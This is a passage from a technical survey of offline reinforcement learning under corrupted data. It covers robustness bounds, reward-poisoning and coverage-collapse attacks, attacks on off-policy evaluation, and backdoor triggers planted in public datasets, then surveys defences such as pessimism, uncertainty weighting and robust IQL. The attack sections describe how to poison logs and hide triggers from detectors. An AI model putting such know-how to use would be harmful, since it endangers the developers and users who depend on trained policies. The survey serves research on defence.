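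*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* finds the same pattern in games with several players. It measures the sum of what each player could gain by changing strategy alone. This sum is almost linear in ε if the log covers every direction, and of order √ε if the log covers only one equilibrium and the ways a single player could deviate from it. The paper does not use ζ because its log contains preferences between trajectories instead of rewards, so the Bellman gap that defines ζ is not well defined.

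### Learning the transition model

The 2024 paper by Ye and colleagues applies the same idea to a learner that already knows the rewards and estimates the transition probabilities directly. Because this learner does not fit value functions, it does not need completeness. It needs only a class ℳ of candidate models that contains the true one. The paper treats ℳ as finite for simplicity.

Such a learner normally picks the model that gives the recorded next states the highest likelihood. Least squares measures errors on a bounded scale, but a log-likelihood has no lower limit. If the true model gives some next state a probability of one in a billion, a single false record of that state lowers its log-likelihood by about 21. Ye and colleagues therefore assume that every candidate's transition probabilities are within a factor of B of the true ones. One record can then change the difference in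 log-likelihood between a candidate and the true model by at most ln B, which is 6.9 for B = 1,000.

The assumption also means that the same next states are possible under every candidate. This rules out learning an unknown deterministic environment, since every candidate would have to predict the same next state.

The algorithm, Corruption-Robust Pessimistic Maximum Likelihood Estimation (CR-PMLE), has four stages:

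1. Compute weights by the same iteration, with the total variation distance between two models' next-state distributions in place of |f − f′|.
2. Find the model with the highest weighted log-likelihood, in which each record's term is divided by its σ.
3. Keep every model whose weighted log-likelihood at each step is within β² of that model's.
4. Choose the policy with the best worst-case value over the models kept.

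Ye and colleagues measure uncertainty by total variation, which lets them bound the effect of corruption on the log-likelihood by the sum, over records, of distortion times uncertainty. The weights then cancel the uncertainty, as they do in least squares, and β is of order ln B · √(ln |ℳ|) + αC.

Here too, a version of the bound depends on weighted coverage along the optimal policy's path. The version without weights needs uniform coverage: for any two models, the squared total variation distance, averaged over the log, must be at least Cov times its largest value at any state and action. For T trajectories the loss is then of order

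H · ln B · √( ln |ℳ| / (T · Cov) ) + CH / (T · Cov)

In linear models, Cov is of order 1/d. With a million trajectories of 20 steps each, Cov = 0.01 and C = 100, the corruption term is 0.2, where an episode's total reward is at most 1. At C = 500 the term reaches 1, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

CR-PMLE's corruption term is no smaller than CR-PEVI's. Since ζ is at most HC/2 for an attacker who changes only transitions, CR-PEVI's bound also gives a term of order CH/T divided by its coverage constant. CR-PMLE has the advantage of not requiring completeness, but its last stage must search jointly over policies and models, which is impractical for large classes. Ye and colleagues leave practical versions to future work.

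### When the corruption level is unknown

Both algorithms use the corruption level to set α. For CR-PEVI, Ye and colleagues suggest α of order 1/√n as a default, though they tune α in their experiments with neural networks. If ζ is at most of order √n, αζ stays bounded, so the radius need not grow and the loss has the same order as on clean data. They support this default with results for online learning but do not prove an offline theorem for it.

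A corruption budget of √n becomes a vanishing share of the log as the log grows, like the √T tolerance described earlier. He et al. show that an online learner for linear bandits can tolerate more corruption only by accepting a larger loss on clean data. If its worst-case regret over K clean rounds is R, corruption of order R/d can make its regret grow in proportion to K. With d = 10 and a million rounds, near-optimal clean regret is about 10,000 and the tolerance is about 1,000, ignoring constants. A learner that accepted a clean regret of K^0.75, or about 32,000, could tolerate about 3,200.

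In the click example, the default can be too cautious or too lax, depending on the number of displays. With 100,000 displays, it allows for a corruption of 316, more than the 100 altered clicks, but it gives A a penalty of 0.63. The learner would then reject A even if the log were clean and all of A's 1,000 displays had led to a click. With 100 million displays and the same 0.1 percent altered, ζ is 100,000, but the default allows for only 10,000. A's penalty falls to 0.02 while its average is still 0.1 too high, so its lower bound is 0.58 against 0.55 for B, and the learner switches to A.

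## The view that a targeted attacker needs only a small budget

The learner in that example shows the wrong ad because every altered click is on ad A. Researchers who design attacks regard this as the realistic case, since someone who tampers with a log for a purpose will change the records that serve it. Tests of robust algorithms often use untargeted corruption instead. Xu and colleagues point out that Zhang and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Ye and colleagues (2023) flip the signs of randomly chosen rewards in their experiments, which may be too weak an attack to show how robust an algorithm is.

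A short calculation supports them. If someone flips the signs of a random share p of the rewards, an average reward of r becomes

(1 − p)r − pr = (1 − 2p)r

With p = 0.3, every average shrinks to 40 percent of its true value, but the ranking of policies stays the same. The ranking reverses only once p exceeds one half. The flips also add noise, which matters less as the log grows. Xu and colleagues similarly found that learners usually do almost as well as on clean data if fewer than half of the rewards have the wrong sign. In the click example, 87 altered records are enough to fool the cautious learner if they all belong to A. If the attacker picked 87 at random, about one would belong to A.

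### Making a learner adopt a chosen policy

Ma and colleagues made the case for targeted attacks in 2019 by considering an attacker who can change only rewards. The attacker has read the log, knows how the learner works, and wants it to adopt a target policy π†. The learner plans in a model built from simple counts and averages, with no penalty for scarce data. Episodes have no fixed end, and a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor γ is below 1.

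Finding the cheapest attack looks hard, because the learner solves an optimisation problem of its own for every log the attacker might produce. But the attacker already knows which policy the learner should end up with. Ma and colleagues can therefore replace the maximum over actions in the Bellman equation with the target policy's action. The attacker then minimises ‖r − r⁰‖_α, where r⁰ holds the original rewards and r the altered ones, subject to three conditions:

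- R̂(s, a) is the average altered reward recorded for (s, a)
- Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P̂(s′ | s, a) Q(s′, π†(s′))
- Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ℓ for every other action a

P̂ is the learner's estimate of the transition probabilities, which does not depend on the rewards, and ℓ > 0 is the target action's required lead over every alternative. The exponent α sets how the size of the attack is measured: 1 for the total change, 2 for the square root of the summed squares, and ∞ for the largest single change. The conditions are linear and the size is convex for α ≥ 1, so standard software can find the smallest attack. The number of altered records is not convex, so this method does not minimise it directly.

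As long as every state–action pair occurs in the log, the problem has a solution for any target policy. The proof constructs one. Give the target action in every state a Q-value of ℓ and every other action a Q-value of 0. Every next state is then worth ℓ, and solving the Bellman equation for the rewards gives

R̂ = (1 − γ)ℓ for target actions and R̂ = −γℓ for all others

An attacker who writes these rewards into the log makes the learner adopt π†, however bad it is.

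This attack may rewrite the whole log, so the proof says nothing about cost. For that, let Δ be the largest amount by which a target action falls short of the best alternative on the clean log, plus ℓ. With T records in the log and n_min records of the rarest pair, Ma and colleagues show that the cheapest attack satisfies

½(1 − γ)Δ · n_min^(1/α) ≤ cost ≤ ½(1 + γ)Δ · T^(1/α)

The bounds are far apart. The click example has only one step, so γ is 0, and Δ is barely more than 0.05 if the attacker wants the learner to choose A. The bounds then put the minimum total change between 25 and 2,500. Against a learner that takes plain averages, the true minimum is 50, because the attacker has to raise the average of 1,000 records by 0.05. If the log allows fractional values, the attacker can spread the change evenly over A's records, and Ma and colleagues prove that an attack of this kind can always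 achieve the minimum total change.

Their smallest example has two states and two actions, stay and move. Staying earns a reward of 1 and moving earns 0, and the log contains each of the four possible records once. With γ = 0.9, staying has a Q-value of 10 and moving has a Q-value of 9. The attacker wants the learner always to move, with the Q-value of moving higher by a lead of ℓ = 1. The smallest attack under the 2-norm swaps the rewards, so that staying earns 0 and moving earns 1. The learner then assigns a Q-value of 10 to moving and 9 to staying, so it moves instead of staying. All four rewards have changed by 1, so the attack has size √4 = 2. Half of this change is needed only to produce the lead. If ℓ were very small, changing each reward by slightly more than one half would be enough.

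This attack changes every record by the full range of the rewards, but a much smaller change can be enough. In one maze task, the best route to the goal avoids certain cells that each carry a penalty of 10, and the attacker wants the agent to take a shorter route through two of them. The attack that minimises the total change alters only one reward, adding 3.27 for a particular action at the goal, while the absolute values of the original rewards sum to 105. The agent can repeat that action forever once it arrives, so arriving sooner outweighs the two penalties. With a discount factor of 0.9, for instance, receiving 3.27 at every step adds up to a discounted total of 32.7.

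The last example is a simulated vehicle whose state consists of its position and velocity in two dimensions. The learner uses 400 records of random driving to estimate how the vehicle moves and the penalty for being in each state. From the clean records, it learns to drive to the point (0, 0). The attacker wants the vehicle to stop at (0, 1) instead, and succeeds by changing the rewards by 0.73 in the 2-norm, compared with a norm of 112.94 for the original rewards. The typical change is about 0.04 per record, and the typical reward has a size of about 5.6. The learned policy responds to position and velocity almost as before, except that it aims for the new destination.

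Minimising the 2-norm tends to spread tiny changes across many records. When Ma and colleagues minimised the total change instead, altering 10 of the 400 rewards had the same effect. The changes add up to 5.44, while the original rewards total 2,088.57. The vehicle's learner fits one quadratic cost function to all 400 records, so a few altered rewards affect its estimates everywhere.

### Attacks on cautious learners

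Xu and colleagues object that this learner is unrealistic, because modern offline algorithms are pessimistic and stay close to what the log covers. That makes them harder to mislead, since the log still shows what a competent driver or doctor did, even if the rewards are corrupted. It also makes them more predictable, which Xu and colleagues use to design an attack for someone who doesn't know which algorithm the learner will run.

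They assume only that the learner returns a policy within some small δ of the best one that the log covers. If the attacker changes nothing but rewards, the log still covers the same policies. The altered log then looks like a clean log from an environment with a different reward function, and the learner picks a covered policy that is nearly the best in that environment. Let J be a policy's true return and Ĵ its return under the altered rewards. The attacker can push the learner's true return below a level V if some covered policy π₁ with J(π₁) < V satisfies

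Ĵ(π₁) > Ĵ(π₂) + δ for every covered policy π₂ with J(π₂) ≥ V

In the policy contrast attack, the attacker trains policies on the log with an ordinary offline algorithm to estimate which covered policies are good and which are bad. The attacker then changes rewards so that the good policies look bad and the bad ones look good. In the experiments, the attacker's algorithm was always different from the victim's.

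The logs come from D4RL, a public benchmark of recorded behaviour, mostly of simulated robots that have to run forward. "Medium" logs come from a partly trained policy, "medium-expert" logs add records from an expert, and "replay" logs contain what a policy recorded during its training. The main victims were three common algorithms:

- Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers its value estimates for actions that the log does not support.
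- Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids estimating such actions at all.
- TD3+BC keeps the learned policy close to the recorded actions.

Xu and colleagues let the attacker change the rewards by the same total amount as flipping 30 percent of them at random would, and capped each change at twice the largest reward. The scores are averages of five runs, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance.

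| Log | Victim | Clean log | Random flips | Policy contrast | All rewards flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | TD3+BC | 91.0 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 13.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | TD3+BC | 105.9 | 99.8 | 82.1 | 16.9 |
| HalfCheetah, replay | IQL | 44.3 | 43.5 | 37.8 | 1.1 |
| Walker2D, medium | CQL | 81.8 | 77.4 | 73.1 | 67.7 |
| Walker2D, replay | IQL | 80.2 | 78.7 | 31.9 | −0.2 |
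| Hopper, replay | CQL | 85.2 | 25.1 | 30.3 | 0.7 |

The summed score falls by 32 percent under the policy contrast attack and by 15 percent under random flips. Most of the damage from random flips comes from the Hopper replay log, where they did slightly more damage than the targeted attack. Without that log, the losses are 25 and 3 percent respectively. Two attacks that Xu and colleagues adapted from online learning also each did more damage than their own attack in one case. One of the two reduced IQL's score on the HalfCheetah replay log to 1.7.

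Choosing which changes to make helps the attacker a good deal, but the budget in these tests is not small. Flipping a reward's sign changes it by twice its size, so flipping 30 percent of the rewards changes the log by about 60 percent of the summed size of all its rewards. The corresponding figure for the ten altered vehicle records is 0.3 percent. Even with this budget, the attacker reduced the score by less than a fifth in three of the six cases. The score also can't fall below that of the worst policy that the log covers well. On the medium Walker2D log, CQL still scored 67.7 after Xu and colleagues flipped every reward.

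### Removing rare behaviour from the log

An attacker who cannot change the rewards might instead reduce the dataset's coverage. In *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Man and colleagues, 2025), the attacker makes small changes to recorded states and actions so that rare sequences of behaviour, such as turns in a log of mostly straight driving, disappear from the data.

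Zhou and colleagues extend the coverage ratio from single actions to sequences by multiplying the ratios for each step. If each of five actions is twice as likely under the policy as in the log, the whole sequence is 32 times as likely. They conclude that the upper bound on the learner's error can grow exponentially with the length of the sequence. An upper bound doesn't show that actual errors grow this way, so support for the view depends on the experiments.

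In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, the attacker altered 1 percent of the records and changed the states and actions in them by at most 5 percent of their size. Across three simulated robots and a driving simulator, four algorithms lost an average of 83 percent of their reward. The loss rose to 90 percent when the attacker could use features from a trained network to find the rare sequences. CQL's reward on Walker2D fell from 3,132 to 438, and an attacker with access to only 1 percent of that log still reduced it to 952. Zhou and colleagues also ran an anomaly detector on a version with 5 percent of the records altered. The detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 12.5 percent, compared with more than 87 percent on other datasets.

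There are reasons for caution about these numbers. One of the four algorithms is behaviour cloning, which ignores rewards and imitates the recorded actions. On HalfCheetah it lost 87 percent of its reward, although 99 percent of the records it imitated were unchanged. In the paper's comparison, deleting the rare sequences did less damage than altering them, which suggests that missing behaviour is not the whole explanation. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the altered records also distort common behaviour. They used only one random seed for each environment, and offline training can vary a lot between seeds.

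### Corrupting the check on a policy

Before using a learned treatment policy, a hospital would want to estimate how well the policy works. Off-policy evaluation produces this estimate from data logged under a different policy. An attacker who distorts the estimate can get a bad policy approved or a good one rejected without affecting the learner.

*Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods* (Lobo, Singh and colleagues, 2024) studies this attack on five evaluation methods. The attacker knows the log, the policy under evaluation and the method, and can change the recorded states in a limited share of the records, each by no more than a fixed distance. Finding the most damaging changes is intractable, so Lobo and colleagues approximate them, and the true worst-case error may be larger than the errors they report.

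In a simulation of HIV treatment, an attack altered 5 percent of the records, each by at most half the typical spread between states. The resulting error depended heavily on the method. Bellman residual minimisation, which fits a value function to the logged data, was off by 334 percent of its original estimate. Three methods that rely only on importance sampling, which reweights recorded episodes by how likely the new policy would have been to produce them, were off by less than 2 percent. A doubly robust method, which combines importance sampling with a fitted value function, was off by 118 percent.

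The two most stable methods divide by the sum of the weights, which may limit the influence of any single record. But the ranking depends on the task. In a simulated car task, the results of value fitting barely changed, while one of those two methods was off by 100 percent.

More exploration in the logged data increased the error of the two weakest methods. When the policy that collected the HIV data took random actions 25 percent of the time instead of 5 percent, the doubly robust method's error rose from 118 to 1,489 percent. Exploration normally improves coverage, but it also widens the gap between the recorded behaviour and the policy under evaluation, which makes the estimates more fragile.

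A targeted attacker chooses which records to alter and what to write in them, and the experiments also separate the effects of these two choices. Random changes to random records caused almost no error. In the HIV and cancer simulations, carefully computed changes to random records did nearly as much damage as the full attack, which also chooses the records. Most of the attacker's advantage in these two tasks therefore came from the content of the changes. Lobo and colleagues suspect that all the records in these tasks have similar influence.

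Standard anomaly detectors did not help much against the attack on the doubly robust method. In the cancer simulation, one detector flagged every altered record but also 26 percent of the clean ones. With 5 percent of the records altered, about five out of six alarms would be false. A second detector flagged 2 percent of the altered records and 5 percent of the clean ones, so the records it flagged were less likely to have been altered than the ones it didn't. Evaluation is also a poor safeguard against an attack on the learner if both use the same log, because the attacker may have corrupted the evaluation too.

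### Backdoors

The attacks described so far make a policy worse, or make it look better or worse than it is, and a trial run could reveal the difference. A backdoor avoids detection in a trial run because the policy fails only when a particular signal, the trigger, appears in its input.

In *BAFFLE*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) study an attacker who supplies or maintains a public dataset. The attacker has no access to the environment or the training process and doesn't know which algorithm a developer will use. In the poisoned records, a trigger occurs together with a harmful action and a good reward, so the learner comes to associate them. The developer downloads the dataset, trains a policy, tests it under ordinary conditions and deploys it. Later the attacker presents the trigger to the policy, for example as a small sign by the road.

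With 10 percent of the records poisoned, nine offline algorithms lost an average of 3.4 percent of their performance under ordinary conditions. When the trigger appeared for 20 consecutive steps, they lost 63.2 percent on Hopper, 53.9 percent on HalfCheetah, 64.7 percent on Walker2D and 47.4 percent in a lane-keeping task. Twenty steps are 2 percent of a full robot episode, but the damage can last longer because a robot that falls over may not get up again.

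Developers often train a downloaded model further on their own data, but doing this with clean data did not remove the backdoor. Performance under the trigger changed by −0.9 to 8.1 percent. Two methods for finding poisoned records had average F1 scores between 0.07 and 0.34, where 1 is perfect, and a third method failed to reconstruct the trigger.

Ordinary tests miss a backdoor because they measure average performance on ordinary inputs. If the trigger occurs by chance in one of every 10,000 episodes and the policy then loses 63 percent of its reward, the average falls by about 0.006 percent, far less than the normal variation between training runs. At that rate, a developer who runs 100 test episodes has about a 1 percent chance of seeing the trigger.

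Pessimism does not help much either. The clean part of the log contains practically no situations with the trigger, so the attacker has falsified nearly all of the evidence about them. If the attacker falsifies a tenth of a log of a million records, 100,000 records contain the trigger. The penalty for scarce data would therefore be small in those situations.

The attacker in *BAFFLE* poisons records chosen at random. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *CS-GBA*, consider one who selects them and can therefore work with 5 percent. They also limit the harmful actions to ones that resemble recorded behaviour, since a conservative algorithm would reject anything too unusual. The victims were CQL, IQL and BCQ, an algorithm that restricts its policy to actions similar to those in the log. These are the rewards for CQL:

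| Robot | No trigger | Every 10th step | Every 20th step | Every 50th step | 20 steps in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 3,430 | 452 | 3,166 | 3,176 | 1,791 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,726 | 2,873 | 3,669 | 4,266 | 4,371 |
| Hopper | 1,941 | 33 | 1,377 | 1,930 | 1,256 |

When the trigger appeared at every tenth step on Walker2D, CQL earned a reward of 452 if the attacker selected the records and 2,972 if the same attack used randomly chosen ones. Under the 10 percent attack from *BAFFLE*, it earned 1,336. Selection made less difference on HalfCheetah, where CQL earned 2,873 with selected records and 3,310 with random ones.

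The effect depends strongly on how often the trigger appears. Walker2D lost less than 8 percent of its reward when the trigger appeared every 20 steps, and Hopper lost almost nothing when it appeared every 50. The attacker therefore needs to control the policy's input for a considerable part of the time, at least on some robots. HalfCheetah does not fall over as easily as the other two, which may be why it lost only 8 percent of its reward from a 20-step burst of the trigger.

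The need to stay hidden also limits the budget. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the share of poisoned records to 10 percent, CQL's reward without the trigger fell to 2,382 on Walker2D and to 937 on Hopper, about half its normal level. A developer would probably notice the drop. Zhao and colleagues argue that their trigger is hard to detect because each of its values lies within the normal range. They did not test it against a detector, so their only evidence for concealment is that the policies behave normally without the trigger.

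### What defenders reply

Defenders can object that these attacks assume too much knowledge. Ma and colleagues' attacker knows the learner's algorithm, and Lobo and colleagues' attacker knows both the policy and the evaluation method. Lobo and colleagues consider this realistic in medicine, where developers often publish models so that others can check them. The policy contrast attack and both backdoor attacks weaken the objection because they work without knowledge of the victim's algorithm. They still require access to the log, and Xu and colleagues list access to the full dataset as a limitation of their attack. A private log is harder to attack than a public benchmark. Backdoor attackers also need access to the policy's inputs after deployment.

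A second reply is that the budgets are large in absolute terms. Five percent of a log of a million records is 50,000 false records, and 10 percent of the Hopper log in *BAFFLE* is 200,000. An outsider who tampers with single entries could hardly do this. Gong and colleagues have someone else in mind, a supplier who could falsify far more than 10 percent and holds back only to avoid notice. The threat then depends on where the data come from. For a hospital that records its own treatments, a 10 percent attack would require a serious breach, whereas a developer who trains on a stranger's upload has no particular reason to expect less. (Whether the theoretical guarantees still mean anything at such shares is a separate question.)

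All of the evidence also comes from simulations. The HIV and cancer patients are modeled with equations, the robots run in a physics engine, and the driving tasks run in a simulator. Real logs are often noisier, which could hide an attack or weaken its effect. Real deployments may have safeguards that the benchmarks lack, such as a doctor who reviews each recommendation.

The most important gap is that none of these experiments attacks a learner with a corruption margin, robust regression or uncertainty weights. They show how small a budget an attacker needs to mislead ordinary offline algorithms, some of which are cautious about scarce data but all of which treat the records they have as accurate. A defence changes the budget needed. In the click example, an attacker must alter 87 records to make the cautious learner switch to A, but 185 if the learner subtracts a margin for 100 altered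 records.

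## The view that caution already gives much of the protection

Ordinary cautious learners sometimes withstand far more corruption than any margin for altered records would cover, as CQL did when Xu, Gumaste and Singh flipped every reward in the medium Walker2D log. Li and colleagues found many such cases and attribute them to pessimism. If they are right, a defender can strengthen an ordinary offline algorithm where it is weak instead of designing a new one around a worst-case amount of corruption. Most experiments on deep offline learning from corrupted logs take this approach.

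### Good policies from wrong rewards

Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents, many of them on logs whose rewards they had set to zero, drawn at random between 0 and 1, or reversed in sign. They tested CQL and IQL; ATAC and PSPI, two algorithms with proven pessimism; and the Decision Transformer, which predicts the next action from a sequence of earlier states, actions and returns.

On the Hopper robot, ATAC often did better with these rewards than both the policy that had collected the data and behaviour cloning. In a few cases it did better than when it learned from the true rewards. It also kept the robot upright for longer.

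A small grid world shows how this can happen. The agent earns +1 for touching a key and −1 for touching lava. The collector stops recording an attempt if the agent touches lava, and otherwise records until the time limit. An agent that reaches the key can stay there indefinitely. Li and colleagues ran pessimistic value iteration on this log with each of the three false rewards, and it learned the same successful policy every time, but behaviour cloning failed.

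Suppose an episode lasts 20 steps and the learner assumes a reward of −1 wherever the log has no data. With reversed signs, touching the lava at step 5 gives a reward of +1. The log has no data for the 15 steps after that, so the lava route has a pessimistic value of −14. A route that reaches the key at step 10 and receives −1 at every step from then on has a value of −11, so the learner prefers the key. The time limit matters because wandering safely for all 20 steps would have a higher value than either route. In the log, attempts that never find the key are cut off, whereas those that find it can continue forever.

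### Pessimism as a constraint

Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct, and they prove that it amounts to a constraint. Let r̃ be the recorded, possibly false reward, and let c(s, a) be 1 if the log's distribution never includes the pair (s, a) and 0 otherwise. A sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves

maximise V_r̃^π subject to V_c^π ≤ 0

where V_r̃^π and V_c^π are the expected discounted sums of r̃ and c under policy π. The learner still maximises the false reward, but only among policies that stay within the data for the whole episode. Behaviour cloning does not have this property. It copies recorded actions one at a time, and some of those actions lead to places where the recording stopped.

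The proof uses the fact that a pessimistic learner does nearly as well as possible under every reward function that matches the logged rewards, whatever its values elsewhere. One such function subtracts a large penalty for every step outside the data. A policy that often left the data would do terribly under that function, so the learner cannot have chosen it.

Whether staying within the data leads to good behaviour depends on the log. Li and colleagues measure this with what they call positive data bias. Take a class of possible false rewards, and for each one consider all policies that solve the constrained problem to within δ. The log is 1/ε-positively biased if every such policy satisfies

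V_r(π*) − V_r(π) ≤ ε + O(δ)

where r is the true reward and π* the optimal policy. (This ε is a loss in return, not a share of records.) The smaller ε is, the less the recorded rewards matter.

The theorem combines the two parts. If the log covers an optimal policy and has a positive bias, a sufficiently pessimistic learner loses at most about ε under the true reward, plus a term that shrinks as the learner becomes more pessimistic and the log grows. The learned policy also rarely leaves the states in the log. This result does not depend on the share of corrupted rewards, so it holds even if every reward is false.

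In the click example, the theorem guarantees little. There is only one step and all ten ads are in the log, so the constraint rules out none of them, and ε is the gap between B and the worst recorded ad. If the log contained only A and B, ε would be 0.05. False rewards could then lower the platform's reward by at most 0.05, but 100 false clicks would still cause that full loss.

### Where the effect fails

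Hopper and Walker2D episodes end when the robot falls, so longer episodes usually have higher scores. On the medium Hopper log, the score is almost proportional to length. ATAC and PSPI generally learned good policies from false rewards on that log, and also on the random Hopper and medium Walker2D logs. On the expert Walker2D and HalfCheetah logs, all five algorithms could reach expert level without true rewards, because those logs contained almost only expert behaviour.

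The effect is weaker on replay logs, where behaviour is so varied that a learner can stay within the data and still perform badly. False rewards generally gave worse results on these logs than true ones. On HalfCheetah, every episode lasts 1,000 steps, so length does not indicate quality, and learners with false rewards mostly did no better than imitation. The medium-expert HalfCheetah log contains complete episodes with scores from 0 to nearly 100, and performance fell as the rewards differed more from the true ones.

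Xu, Gumaste and Singh's completely flipped replay logs fit this pattern, since IQL and CQL lost almost their whole score on them. But the two groups disagree about CQL on Walker2D, where Li and colleagues report that it failed almost completely with false rewards, except on the expert log. The data may explain the disagreement. Before training on false rewards, Li and colleagues removed the records that mark the end of an episode. Such a record implies a future value of zero, which looks attractive if all other rewards are negative.

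Li and colleagues estimate the bias of a real log by dividing the best achievable return by the difference between that return and the worst return from the three false rewards. If the best return is 100 and the worst of the three is 80, the estimate is 5. If the worst is 0, the estimate is 1. They recommend this check for benchmarks, since an algorithm may score well because of the log rather than its use of rewards. The check can't be run on an attacked log, because computing these returns requires the true reward.

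The effect also appeared in robot manipulation. For each of 15 tasks, Li and colleagues recorded 10 attempts by a scripted policy and 100 by a noisy version of it, and stopped failed attempts after 500 steps. Failed attempts lasted longer than successful ones, so with random rewards they collected more in total. ATAC and PSPI nevertheless matched or beat behaviour cloning on most tasks. On a safety benchmark, the researchers deleted every record with a safety cost and trained the same two algorithms on the rest. The trained policies performed comparably to the best specialised methods, although they remained unsafe on some tasks.

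### How an attacker can use the constraint

In all of this, the recorded states, actions and next states are genuine. The grid-world learner avoids the lava because the recording stops there. An attacker who can write transitions could bring the lava within the data by adding records in which an agent stands in it and carries on unharmed. With only one such record, the learner would still apply a large penalty for scarce data. The number of false records needed to shrink that penalty depends on how common the alternatives are, but it may be a tiny share of a large log.

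An attacker who can change only rewards can still choose which of the policies covered by the log the learner adopts. The policy contrast attack does this by making bad covered policies look good. The worst covered policy limits the damage, and this policy is good in a log of expert driving but close to useless in a replay log.

A data supplier could also bias the data without falsifying any of it. If the supplier publishes only complete episodes that follow a particular route, a cautious learner will tend to follow that route too. Li and colleagues warn that a log's bias can conflict with what the user intends, and that even correct rewards would then not produce the right behaviour.

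Relying on caution also calls for different data than robust regression does. Zhang and colleagues' strongest guarantee needs full coverage, whereas the survival instinct works best on a narrow log without bad behaviour. Li and colleagues argue that more diverse data can make a learner more sensitive to wrong rewards. A hospital with careful doctors and unreliable outcome measurements might do better with a narrow log, but it would have to trust its records of what the doctors did.

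### Weighting by disagreement

In 2023, Ye and colleagues turned their theory of uncertainty weights into a practical algorithm called UWMSG. It builds on MSG, a pessimistic method that trains several neural networks, ten in this case, to estimate the Q-function independently. MSG chooses actions by a lower bound that falls as the estimates spread out. UWMSG also uses this spread to weight the records. If v is the variance of the ten estimates for a record's state and action, the algorithm divides the record's squared error by max(1, √v), up to a scale factor that the researchers tune.

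Ye and colleagues corrupted either the rewards or the next states, randomly or adversarially, and averaged the results over 10 random seeds. Across three robots, UWMSG averaged a return of 2,212.8, compared with 1,083.6 for MSG without weights. EDAC and SAC-N, two other pessimistic methods that use groups of networks, averaged 630.0 and 607.1.

About two thirds of UWMSG's gain over MSG comes from HalfCheetah, where returns are on a larger scale. Across Hopper and Walker2D alone, UWMSG averaged 1,583 and MSG 1,037, a gain of 53 percent. The improvement is smallest for adversarial rewards on Hopper, where UWMSG reached 751 and MSG 651. With random reward corruption on HalfCheetah, SAC-N did as well as UWMSG without any weights.

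The practical weights, unlike the theoretical ones, can change when an attacker alters only rewards, because the ten networks learn from those rewards. But if the false records are consistent with one another, the networks may also give similar estimates. In the click example, ten averages from random resamples of A's altered records would all lie near 0.60, with a typical spread of about 0.015. This spread is far too small to lower any weights or bring A's lower bound below B's.

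### Robust IQL

Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, compared common algorithms on corrupted logs and found IQL the most resistant. They attribute this mainly to the way it learns its policy. IQL imitates the recorded actions, and the weight of each is

exp( β · (Q(s, a) − V(s)) )

where β is a constant. Actions with better than average estimated values therefore count for more. False rewards can change how strongly IQL imitates a recorded action, but they give it no reason to prefer an action that nobody took.

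A theorem in the same paper bounds the difference between the policies that IQL learns from clean and corrupted data. Besides ordinary imitation errors, the bound contains the term

2R_max / (1 − γ)² · √(Mζ/N)

where R_max is the largest reward, γ the discount factor, M a coverage ratio and ζ a measure of total corruption that also includes altered states and actions. The term vanishes if ζ grows more slowly than the log. However, it is too large to explain the experiments. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, two policies can differ by at most 200, and the term exceeds 200 unless Mζ/N is below 0.0001. The theorem also takes for granted that IQL has found the correct optimal value function, which is the part that corrupted data make difficult.

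IQL had one clear weakness, which was altered next states. On Hopper, corrupting them at random reduced its score to 1.3. A false next state can have a wildly wrong value, so the targets for the Q-function contain extreme outliers. Robust IQL (RIQL) makes three changes:

- It normalises states and next states to a common mean and variance, so that features with large values do not dominate.
- It replaces the squared error with the Huber loss, which is x²/(2δ) for errors x of size up to δ and |x| − δ/2 beyond that. No single record can then pull the fit with more than a fixed force.
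- It trains several Q-functions and uses a low quantile of their estimates. Plain IQL takes the smaller of two, which under corrupted next states can drive values down without end.

The quantile also lets the learner penalise recorded actions on which the Q-functions disagree, whereas ordinary pessimism mainly penalises actions missing from the log.

The tests used replay logs of three robots. Yang, Zhong and colleagues altered 30 percent of the records, one element at a time. Random noise reached up to one standard deviation. Adversarial noise came from a gradient attack on value functions that they had trained beforehand, except for rewards, whose signs they simply reversed. They then tested the learned policies in the clean environment. These are average scores on the scale where 100 is expert performance:

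| Method | Random corruption | Drop from clean data | Adversarial corruption | Drop from clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 23.7 | 0.4% | 20.5 | 13.4% |
| EDAC | 23.5 | 68.5% | 21.7 | 71.2% |
| MSG | 17.0 | 61.5% | 13.7 | 69.9% |
| CQL | 35.5 | 42.3% | 26.6 | 66.8% |
| IQL | 43.6 | 31.2% | 33.1 | 46.0% |
| RIQL | 60.0 | 17.0% | 56.2 | 22.0% |

RIQL improved most on IQL where IQL was weakest. With randomly corrupted next states, RIQL scored 51.5 on Hopper, and on Walker2D it scored 78.2 compared with IQL's 17.7. Altered observations remained the hardest case. On HalfCheetah with random noise in the observations, RIQL scored 27.3, below behaviour cloning's 33.4.

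These results are evidence against the simplest form of the view, that more caution means more protection. EDAC and MSG, which of these methods most directly subtract a penalty for uncertainty, lost the largest share of their scores. Imitation helped more than pessimism did. The results do not contradict Li and colleagues, who found the survival instinct weakest on replay logs and studied only false rewards. But they suggest that a defender whose log is varied or contains false next states should not rely on pessimism alone.

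EDAC also scored higher with adversarial rewards than with random reward noise on all three robots, for instance 57.3 against 4.3 on Walker2D. As noted earlier, random sign flips at this rate leave the ranking of policies intact on average.

### Sequence models

Newer methods have beaten the 2023 scores in at least some settings. *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the unmodified Decision Transformer often does better than methods designed for corrupted data, especially when the log is small. The Decision Transformer predicts actions directly without estimating a Q-function, so errors cannot spread backwards from one value estimate to the next.

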